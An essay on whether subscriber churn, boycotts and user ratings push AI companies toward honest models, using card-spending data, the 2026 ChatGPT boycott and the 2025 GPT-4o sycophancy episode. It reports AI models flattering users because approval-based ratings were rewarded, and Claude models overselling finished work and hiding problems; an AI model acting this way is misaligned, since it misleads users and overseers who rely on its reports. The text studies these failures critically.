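# Will Market Feedback Still Discipline AI Behavior Once Users Lose Purchasing Power?

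## How are users supposed to keep AI companies in line?

Market discipline is the pressure on a company to behave well because behaving badly costs it revenue. It acts on restaurants and airlines, and many people expect it to act on AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies sell their models to individual subscribers and businesses, who can stop paying.

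A subscriber asks an AI assistant for evidence on a back-pain treatment, looks up the journal article it cites and finds that the article doesn't exist. After this happens a second time, the subscriber presses the thumbs-down button, cancels the $20-a-month plan and signs up with a rival.

That cancellation makes the assistant more honest only if several steps all happen. The user has to notice the fault and react to it. The company has to pick up the reaction in its data, and either lose money over it or fear that it will. Then someone has to change how the company trains the model, or which version it releases. Any of these steps can fail. A reader who never looks up the article stays happy. One lost subscription is too small to matter, so the company responds only when many people leave and it sees a rise in churn, the share of customers who stop using or paying for a service in a given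 period. Churn figures don't show why customers left, and managers may blame the price. Even a company that finds the true cause could train the model to give fewer references instead of training it to stop inventing them, since either change would end the complaints.

### How a reaction reaches the model

User reactions can influence a model at two points, training and release. OpenAI described both in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. A model first learns from a very large body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several "reward signals": whether the answer is correct, whether it is helpful and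 safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be one of these signals, and their effect on the model depends on how much weight the company gives them relative to the others.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, and its own experts try the model by hand. It then runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares it with the old one. The company looks at users' ratings, their preferences between side-by-side responses, and their patterns of use. Good results on these satisfaction metrics count in favor of a launch.

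The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used the results to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily on these comparisons did well with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. So training on users' preferences can make a model more popular without making it much more competent.

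Free users' ratings can go into the same data as paying customers' ratings. A company still has a commercial reason to collect them if it expects people who like the product to keep using it, and expects that use to bring in revenue eventually.

Almost all of this chain occurred at Anthropic in spring 2026. For six weeks, users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, complained that the quality of its work had dropped. Several heavy users said they had canceled, Fortune (2026) reported, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic then published a postmortem in which it attributed the decline to three unrelated product changes it had shipped in March and April, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule,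 so users described very different symptoms. The company fixed the faults, promised stricter testing before future updates and reset all subscribers' usage limits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

This is a favorable case for market discipline, because programmers can often tell when code fails and they could switch to a competitor. One user complained that Anthropic had admitted the problem only on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Even so, the response took six weeks, and it's unclear how much of it came from lost subscriptions and how much from public embarrassment. Anthropic was also fixing accidental faults that it had no evident interest in keeping, so the case is a weak guide to what a company does when the bad behavior is profitable.

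Fear of losing customers can redirect a company before it loses many. In December 2025 the Associated Press, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" and delayed other products to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released a strong competitor, Gemini 3. In a memo, Altman asked for more speed, reliability and personalization, and users can notice at least the speed within minutes. The fear had some basis. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which also relied on the Journal, reported that by April 2026 OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained ground, and was still struggling with subscribers leaving.

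### Leaving and complaining

The subscriber with the invented reference responded in the two ways that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice, terms researchers still use. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines what makes failing organizations recover. Customers exit when they respond to poor quality by leaving or switching to a rival, and they use voice when they complain, protest or press for change. Exit costs the company money but gives it little information about why customers left. Customers who use voice can explain a great deal, but doing so takes effort, and a company can ignore them if nobody seems likely to leave.

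Hirschman thought that a company recovers best when some of its customers are alert and others are slower to react. The alert ones react early, which warns managers of a problem, while the slower ones keep paying, which gives managers the time and money to fix it. If everyone left at the first lapse, the company would go under before it could improve. Loyalty helps for a similar reason, because attached customers tend to stay and argue for a while before they leave.

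Hirschman also argues that when quality falls, the customers who care most about it are often the first to leave, if they have an acceptable alternative. They are also the people who would have complained most forcefully. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway kept performing badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The shippers who would have made the most trouble switched to trucks, and the railway could fall back on public money. Hirschman used the term "lazy monopoly" for an organization that is content to be mediocre. A little competition can make life easier for such an organization by giving its most demanding customers somewhere else to go.

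Suppose an AI company's assistant has 1,000 subscribers, and 100 of them check its references. Those 100 rate it badly and the other 900 rate it well, so its approval is 90%. If 80 of the checkers then cancel, 900 of the remaining 920 subscribers are satisfied, and approval rises to about 98% even though the model is no more reliable. Revenue falls by 8%, and a company that watches revenue closely may investigate. But if 80 less careful customers sign up in the same month, total revenue doesn't fall.

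Customers also can't punish a fault by switching companies if every rival has the same fault. If every assistant sometimes invents references, each company loses some customers over it but gains others who left rivals for the same reason, so no company loses much overall.

Later research supports Hirschman's attention to voice but complicates the relation between voice and competition. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models complaints as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers, and concludes that voice is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets, where a few firms do most of the business. It tests the model on tweets to large US airlines and finds that people tweeted more when service got worse. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) shows that in theory complaints could either rise or fall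 as an industry's structure changes, but its data on local telephone service give considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture about how customers respond. Both studies concern services whose failures customers can easily recognize, such as a late flight, whereas users notice a reference invented by an AI only if they check it.

### The case for trusting the market

Matthew Barnett's *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* (2024) argues that market forces and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than their developers' personal values will. In this view, companies usually cater to their customers, and those that don't tend to lose out to companies that do. Barnett saw this already happening with products such as GPT-4 and expected it to continue because he thought AI would improve step by step. There would be no single "first AGI" (artificial general intelligence,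 roughly a system that can do most of what people can do) whose makers could install their own preferences.

Barnett assumed that researchers will solve the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers choose. Barnett also conceded that the enormous cost of training could weaken competition by leaving a few firms in control, and that developers might grow rich enough to gain unusual political power. Barnett didn't think these points were strong enough to overturn the conclusion.

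*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to a book that predicts human extinction from advanced AI, points out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. It credits ordinary product development, in which OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them in later versions. Users are an important part of that process, since many problems appear only when many people use a model for their own purposes.

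Will Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argued that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. This was a response to the common worry that companies in a race will skimp on testing. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behavior. A second model then scores the behavior, which gives developers a score they can work to improve. Rinehart reported that misalignment on these audits fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

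Rinehart made an exception for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI sells into the same market as the others, so competition alone can't be enough to produce the improvement. The audits also don't show how much of the progress came from customers rather than from researchers who cared about the problem or executives who feared a scandal. Rinehart warned that the trend might not continue after the next large jump in capability.

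### Customers reward what they can see

The main objection to the optimists is that customers will pay as much for a model whose faults they never discover as for one whose faults have been fixed. The market therefore rewards companies for making models that appear good. That may be enough when customers can easily check whether a model is as good as it appears, but when they can't, the market can reward a model for hiding its mistakes well.

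Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a first-hand account of that gap. Its author worked mainly with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two Claude models from before the summer of 2026, and checked their work. The models often oversold what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The author's impression was that models were improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good. This is one person's experience, and the author acknowledges using the models in unusually demanding ways.

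The essay gives commercial incentives some weight. Overselling annoys paying customers, and the essay estimates about a 70% chance that companies will greatly reduce it within a year for work like the author's own. It is more doubtful about tasks where even experts disagree on what a good answer is. A company can satisfy most of its customers by collecting good training data for commercially important work that is easy to verify, and this may do little for other work. The subscriber can easily catch a made-up article, but a slanted summary of a real one is much harder to catch, and few people will cancel over it.

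### What users could lose

Users could lose their influence over AI companies in three ways. They could run out of money, so that a threat to cancel costs the company nothing. They could become unable to leave because their employer chose the assistant, it holds years of their records, or it has no remaining rivals. They could also lose the ability to judge quality as models take on work that users can't check. These losses may not occur together, since a rich patient may still be a poor judge of medical advice, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

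Absolute purchasing power is the quantity of goods and services a person can afford. Relative purchasing power is the share of all spending, or of a company's revenue, that comes from a group of people. AI could increase ordinary people's absolute purchasing power while greatly reducing their relative purchasing power.

Suppose an AI company takes in $60 million a year from ordinary users and $40 million from other buyers, such as corporations and governments. It is considering a change to its model that users dislike and the other buyers want. Making the change would lose it a third of its revenue from users, or $20 million. Refusing would lose it 5% of its revenue from the other buyers, or $2 million, so the company sides with its users. Some years later, users spend $90 million a year and the other buyers spend $810 million. At the same rates of loss, making the change would cost the company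 $30 million and refusing would cost it $40.5 million. The company now makes the change, even though its users can afford more than they could before.

A small share of revenue hurts users most when a buyer with a larger share wants something different. If the other buyers were indifferent to the change, the company would have more reason to listen to its users in the later year, because it would have $30 million at stake instead of $20 million.

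Barnett's argument depends on users' spending power more than it first appears to. Companies that cater to customers give the most weight to those who spend the most, and ordinary people's spending today comes largely from wages. Some researchers worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI takes over the work that gave it to them. A collapse in ordinary users' spending power is a scenario, not an established forecast. But if it left users supplying only a very small share of AI companies' revenue, would those companies still have a reason to give them honest and helpful models?

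## How much leverage do users have over AI companies today?

Few Americans pay for AI, and most who start paying stop within a year. The most detailed evidence is in *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses US credit and debit card records to track payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The records cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. They exclude free users and business accounts, so they can only show how much pressure comes from individual subscribers.

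### Who pays

*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) found that 2.9% of US consumers paid at least one of four AI companies in April 2026. OpenAI was paid by 2.4% of consumers and Anthropic by 0.5%. Nearly all paying users were on plans that cost $30 a month or less. The researchers counted only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, because people who mostly use a card outside the dataset could have distorted these figures. That left 82 million consumers.

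Banks report similar figures for their own customers. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of households paid for AI, with a median payment of $20 a month. According to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, the bank PNC found that about 2% of households paid for AI, while 5% spent money on sports betting apps.

Surveys give much higher numbers. Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free* reported that 22% of consumers in US homes with internet used a paid AI tool in the second quarter of 2026. Some of them had access through an employer, so the payment wouldn't appear on a personal card. These employees can complain about the tool but have no subscription to cancel.

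Far more people use AI than pay for it. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Compared with the 2.9% who pay, that suggests roughly one paying customer for every 17 users, though the two figures come from different groups of people.

The people who pay are also better off than average. Egan and colleagues found that people earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning less than $50,000. PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026), which divided the bank's customer households into thirds by income, found a wider gap. In January 2026, 3.0% of the top third paid for AI, compared with 1.3% of the middle third and 0.6% of the bottom third. The two studies used different income brackets, and the 20-transaction rule may have removed many poorer people who seldom use a card.

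On either measure, a company that watches its subscription revenue learns more about what richer users want than about what poorer users want. If an assistant gave bad advice about claiming unemployment benefits, many of the people it harmed would have no subscription to cancel.

### How easily subscribers leave

In the card study's figures, reported by Kitson (2026) in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, 77% of people who start paying OpenAI still pay after one month, 65% after three, 55% after six and about 45% after a year. Anthropic keeps about 65% for a month and 30% for a year, and Google keeps just over 20% for a year. Customers who have already paid for a while are more likely to stay, with retention of roughly 70% to 90% (presumably from one month to the next), compared with about 95% for Netflix and Spotify.

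At OpenAI's rate, 55 of every 100 new subscribers are gone within a year, and the company has to replace them to keep its subscriber count steady. That gives it a strong reason to care what subscribers think. But many of them may not have left in protest or gone to a rival. Some may have returned to the free version, finished the project they signed up for, or started paying in a way the card records don't capture. The records also don't show whether customers who canceled were unhappy with the answers.

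The evidence of switching is better around the release of new models. Kitson reported that when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of the other company's customers who start paying for it rises by about 25%, and is still 23% higher the following month. These are proportional increases in what may be a small number. If 20 of every 1,000 people who paid only for ChatGPT would normally start paying for Claude in a given month, a 25% rise would make it 25. Some of those 25 might keep paying for ChatGPT.

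Subscribers react much more strongly to price. The researchers used the card data to model how consumers choose between services, and estimated that a 10% price increase cuts demand by 46%. At that rate, a service with 1,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would lose 460 of them if it raised the price to $22, and its monthly revenue would fall from $20,000 to $11,880. A 10% drop in reliability might not drive away as many people, because every subscriber can see the price but few can measure reliability.

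Egan and colleagues also found that people differ widely in how much they want AI, but much less in which company they want it from. Someone who values ChatGPT tends to value Claude too. Paying for several services at once is common, but has become less so as their capabilities have grown more alike. The researchers conclude that companies will have limited power to raise prices unless one builds a model whose quality the others can't match.

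So far, prices fit that conclusion. The economist Jason Furman argued that easy switching has forced companies to pass the gains from innovation on to users, in an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026). OpenAI introduced its $20 subscription in 2023 and hadn't changed the price three years later, although the product had improved enormously. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports that Google cut its cheapest plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026. Users clearly have some leverage over price and features, but this evidence doesn't show whether they also reward honesty.

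Some evidence suggests that AI companies are not simply fighting over the same customers. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that every major model launch it tracked coincided with growth in the whole market. Claude's user base grew when OpenAI released a model, and ChatGPT's grew when Anthropic released one. This can happen even if some paying customers switch, since people who pay nothing can try a second assistant without giving up the first. But market growth weakens the warning a company gets from losing customers, because newcomers can more than replace them.

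### Are subscriptions getting stickier?

PNC's data seem to point the other way. The bank found that households with an AI subscription had kept it for 7.5 consecutive months on average, up from 4.4 months at the start of 2024. It said subscriptions were "getting stickier" and took this as a sign that many users were finding lasting value in them.

The two studies measure different things. Egan and colleagues follow everyone who signs up and check how many are still paying a year later. PNC looks at how long current paying households have been paying, so its average leaves out people who signed up and quickly left.

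PNC's average can also rise simply because the market is getting older. Suppose 100 people subscribe to a new service each month, starting in January. Seventy cancel before their second payment, and the other 30 stay indefinitely. In June the service has 250 subscribers, who have been paying for 2.8 months on average. In December it has 430, and the average has doubled to 5.6 months, even though new subscribers are no more likely to stay than they were in January.

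Something like this must explain part of PNC's result. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's $20 plan was less than a year old, so nobody could have subscribed to it for a full year. But PNC's customers increased their spending on AI by 150% in the year to January 2026, and the new subscribers behind that growth would have pulled the average subscription length down. Subscribers may have become more loyal, but we can't tell from that average.

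Figures from YipitData, a company that analyzes consumer purchases, fall between the two. Among US panelists who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025, six-month retention was 72.5% for those who also paid for Claude and 80.4% for those who didn't. Both rates are well above the 55% for OpenAI's new customers, probably because the December group included people who had subscribed long before. The difference suggests that it's easier to drop one assistant when you already have another, although people who pay for two may also be more inclined to experiment.

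### Subscribers who forget to cancel

Some subscribers stay because they have forgotten that they are paying. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used card records to study ten popular subscription services. Subscriptions normally renew automatically, but when a bank replaces a customer's card, the charge may fail, and the customer then has to enter the new card's details to keep the service. Cancellations rose sharply in the months when cards were replaced, which suggests that many customers had been paying for something they would have dropped if they had thought about it.

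The researchers estimated that this inattention raised the companies' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what it would be if customers were always attentive. They didn't study AI subscriptions, and the high turnover among AI customers suggests that many remember to cancel. But AI companies use the same kind of automatic renewal.

Inattention slows exit and makes it harder for a company to notice. Suppose an assistant with 1,000 subscribers at $20 a month gets worse, and 200 of them would now rather not pay for it. If all 200 cancel at once, monthly revenue falls by 20%. If only one in ten of the remaining dissatisfied subscribers cancels each month, 146 of the 200 are still paying after three months, and revenue has fallen by about 5%. A manager could easily mistake that for an ordinary fluctuation. Some of PNC's long subscriptions may belong to people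 like these.

### What it costs to lose a user

The effect of a cancellation also depends on how much of a company's revenue comes from subscribers. According to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite, consumer subscriptions supplied about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026. At Anthropic, which has traditionally sold to businesses, consumers supply about 20%. If each company lost a tenth of its consumer revenue, OpenAI would lose about 6% of its total revenue and Anthropic about 2%.

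OpenAI's figure matters for the larger question because consumers lost relative purchasing power there while the number of people paying for AI was growing.

Revenue also overstates what a company loses when a subscriber leaves, because the company no longer has to pay for the computing that the subscriber used. A standard result in economics gives a rough idea of how much profit is at stake. If a company sets its price to make the most profit, its margin on each sale, as a fraction of the price, is

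margin = 1 / elasticity of demand,

where the elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. A 46% fall for a 10% price increase implies an elasticity of about 4.6, and so a margin of about 22%, or a little over $4 on a $20 subscription. The same price sensitivity that makes customers willing to leave also makes each of them less profitable to keep.

The actual margin could be lower, since AI companies may be charging less now to grow. PNC's senior economist, Brian LeBlanc, told CBS News that the big companies were competing for market share and would eventually have to find a way to cover their costs. With a flat monthly fee, the heaviest users can also cost more to serve than they pay. Losing some of them might save a company money, at least until it raised its prices.

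Free users have even less direct leverage. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers in June 2026. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, thought that number could quadruple but expected that subscribers would always be a minority of users. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses no subscription revenue and saves some computing.

The company still has reasons to want that person to stay. Free users supply ratings, they may subscribe later, and advertisers may pay to reach them. Egan and colleagues point out that AI companies generally don't train models on their business customers' data, so consumers matter more as a source of training data than their share of revenue would suggest.

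Even so, much of a free user's commercial value depends on someone being able to spend money later. Suppose a company expects one free user in 20 to subscribe eventually, for ten months at $20 a month. Each free user is worth $10 in expected revenue, before costs. If incomes fell so far that only one in 100 would subscribe, each would be worth $2. Free users would lose most of this leverage even though they had never paid anything.

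Google depends less on its AI users' payments than OpenAI does. Cohen and colleagues estimated that its Gemini assistant had a 12% market share but almost no direct revenue, and that Google's other businesses in effect paid for it. A boycott by Gemini subscribers would cost Google little unless it spread to those other businesses.

### Business customers

Businesses supply much of AI companies' non-consumer revenue, and in theory they can switch providers even more easily than consumers can. Many of them reach models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A developer using OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through a single API, can often change models by editing one line of code.

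Many developers use several models at once, and new releases can attract users within days. Yet demand for some companies' models, including Anthropic's, has been more persistent than the ease of switching would suggest. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, much of its early use came from developers who had switched from the previous Claude model. One likely reason is that a business that has spent months testing its product with one model has to test it again with another, even if the code is easy to change.

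Business customers also don't all want the best model. At least 90% of the text processed on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service went to models well below the best available. Less capable models dominate some uses, such as translation and role play, and for many purposes the extra capability of a leading model doesn't seem to justify its price. This gives businesses a wide choice of acceptable suppliers, which should help them bargain. It also means an AI company can lose a customer to a cheaper model that is no more honest than its own.

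AI customers could become much less likely to leave, judging by established business software. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a survey in which the median company selling software subscriptions to other businesses kept 91% of its existing revenue over a year. This figure measures revenue, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of individual customers who stay. But if AI becomes as deeply embedded in a company's work as its accounting software, the company will probably find it harder to leave its AI provider.

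### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

The clearest attempt by users to punish an AI company began in late February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to provide its models to the Pentagon. Anthropic had just fallen out with the Pentagon because it wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Many ChatGPT users thought OpenAI had taken advantage of the dispute, and some called for a boycott. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next. Claude climbed to the top of Apple's US App Store. Within days, OpenAI said it would add explicit language against domestic surveillance to the contract.

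A 295% increase means that almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before, but it doesn't measure what fraction of users left. Suppose an app has a million users and 1,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day. After a 295% increase, 3,950 people delete it, and the extra 2,950 are about 0.3% of all users. If the surge stayed at that level for a week, the extra deletions would total only about 2%. Some of the people who deleted ChatGPT would have been free users, and others might have kept using it in a browser. Deleting the app doesn't necessarily cancel a subscription either.

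The App Store ranking is also easy to misread because it reflects recent downloads, not total users. In March 2026, Cohen and colleagues put ChatGPT's market share at around 79% and Claude's at under 1%.

Claude's gains lasted at least some weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* reported that an analysis of card transactions from about 28 million US consumers found record numbers of paying Claude subscribers in late March. In the larger card study, the number of people paying Anthropic tripled between January and April. But Anthropic had also released Claude 4.6 in February, and Kitson linked the growth to that model. The two events were too close together to separate their effects using monthly totals.

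OpenAI's losses were probably modest. If Anthropic's customers tripled to reach 0.5% of US consumers, it gained about 0.33% of consumers, or roughly one new Claude customer for every seven people who were paying OpenAI in April. Some of these new customers had probably never paid for ChatGPT, and others may have kept both. YipitData's six-month retention figures span the whole boycott, and in both of its groups more than 70% of people paying for ChatGPT in December were still paying in June. OpenAI struggled to keep subscribers that spring, but it also faced stronger competition, and there is no good estimate of how many people left over the Pentagon deal and stayed away.

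Users plausibly helped bring about the amendment. OpenAI announced it very soon after the uninstalls, and a company that earns most of its revenue from consumers has reason to worry about a boycott before it knows how large the losses will be. But OpenAI's own employees and outside critics were also objecting, and any of these pressures might have been enough. Even if users helped change the contract's terms, they didn't get OpenAI to drop the customer they objected to.

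The boycott was also about the company's conduct, not its model's behavior, so people could join without ever having noticed a mistake in ChatGPT's answers. The Pentagon deal was public, news organizations explained what was wrong with it, and a well-known rival had just taken the opposite position. Few faults in a model's answers are that easy to see or organize around.

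## Does user pressure favor honest and helpful models?

In April 2025, users noticed that an OpenAI model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI removed the fault within days, but users' own ratings had helped to cause it.

### The GPT-4o update

The update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable responses.

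A small change in how heavily training weights user approval can make a model more flattering. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank response scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. If approval makes up half of the total score, the frank response wins by 0.75 to 0.70. If approval makes up 70%, the flattering response wins by 0.74 to 0.69. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though nobody at the company asked for it.

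OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the problem. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the users' approval over their doubts and launched the update. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a later New York Times report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and lost the argument.

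OpenAI's GPT‑4o update reached all users on Friday, April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked the users who had spoken up.

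User ratings helped produce the fault that user complaints later helped end. One likely reason for the difference is that people rate one response at a time. A user who is told that an idea is brilliant may be pleased, but may feel differently on learning that ChatGPT has been praising everybody's ideas, including the terrible ones. OpenAI's account of the rollback doesn't mention cancellations, and the company acted too quickly to have waited to see how many subscribers it would lose.

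Satisfied users had given an earlier warning. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation republished by The Star, reports that in March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some believed it was explaining mysteries of the universe. These people weren't complaining, and their conversations would probably have scored well on any satisfaction metric.

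### Users bring GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that even people without AI-related delusions had become strongly attached to a particular model.

Some of the protesters may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or writing style, or just disliked losing a familiar tool without warning. They weren't necessarily asking for flattery, since OpenAI had already withdrawn the April version. But the company had replaced GPT-4o with a model it considered more honest, and user pressure pushed it back toward the old one.

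The pressure continued after the old model returned. That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The Decoder, also drawing on the Times, reported that the company wanted 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This is fairly direct evidence that competition can lead a company to see a safety improvement as a commercial problem.

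A second protest had less effect. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, and that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model each day. They were a tiny part of OpenAI's business, about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Many of them objected that the newer GPT-5.2 was colder, but three days before the deadline OpenAI still planned to retire GPT-4o.

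### What people prefer in experiments

Protesters are an unusual group, so experiments give a better idea of what ordinary users like. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how much existing models flatter people. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models told the writer that they weren't at fault.

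The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an AI response that either defended or criticized them. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. In both, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. The sycophantic responses also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical model that way, so many apparently didn't realize that it was flattering them.

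In the second experiment, though, Cheng and colleagues had instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Most people would rather talk to a supporter than to someone determined to condemn them, so a balanced adviser might have done better.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, also tested a balanced adviser. They had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three versions of the same model, in random order and without labels. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was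 easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

These people chose after only three exchanges with each version, and flattery might lose its appeal over time, as OpenAI seemed to hope when it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But in another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people among the three versions and a group that used no AI. The AI users had 12 conversations over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful than the others found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers paid participants to come back, so we can't tell who would have kept using the model otherwise,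 and some harms from bad advice take longer than three weeks to appear.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares one model under four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions. Each version was asked factual questions, and a simulated user then argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. The objective version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Without this pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

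Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. The objective version did worst. Participants found it less satisfying than the baseline (an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41), less respectful, and less trustworthy. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

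In the other experiments, the ordinary assistant was already quite sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's baseline agreed with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral, and Cheng and colleagues confirmed that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. So a company that makes its assistant much franker than today's may lose approval, while one that makes it even more flattering may gain little. Naveed and Fain could have missed a small gain from extra flattery, since only about 50 people used each version.

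Their study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the factual questions and the policy discussions were separate tasks, and nobody in the discussions chose between a true answer and a false one. The objective version might also have scored lower because of its tone. If so, a company could change the tone without making the model less accurate, and user pressure would do much less harm.

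Frankness didn't obviously help people either. In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those using the objective version added the most text, but the finished emails didn't differ significantly in quality when graded by a model. A customer who wanted help with a simple email would have little reason to put up with the blunter assistant.

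### What users do outside the laboratory

Ratings from real conversations suggest that users turn against bad advice once they see its results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked leading them toward false beliefs, or toward judgments and actions that weren't really their own. Their ratings were well below average when they seemed to have actually adopted such judgments or acted in such ways, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

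A plausible explanation is that people can regret an action while they still remember the advice that led to it. A user who sends an ex-partner a disastrous message on a model's advice knows that something went wrong, but a user who has come to believe in an imaginary conspiracy thinks the model was helpful and will rate it highly.

Some users check chatbots for flattery and resent it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user tested the model by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported all of them. Others asked Claude or Gemini the same question they had asked ChatGPT and got criticism instead of praise. Users like these could reward a franker company by switching to it. But the researchers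 also found people who wanted affirmation, particularly while dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, so a company that listened to the whole forum would face conflicting demands.

### Training a model to win over an audience

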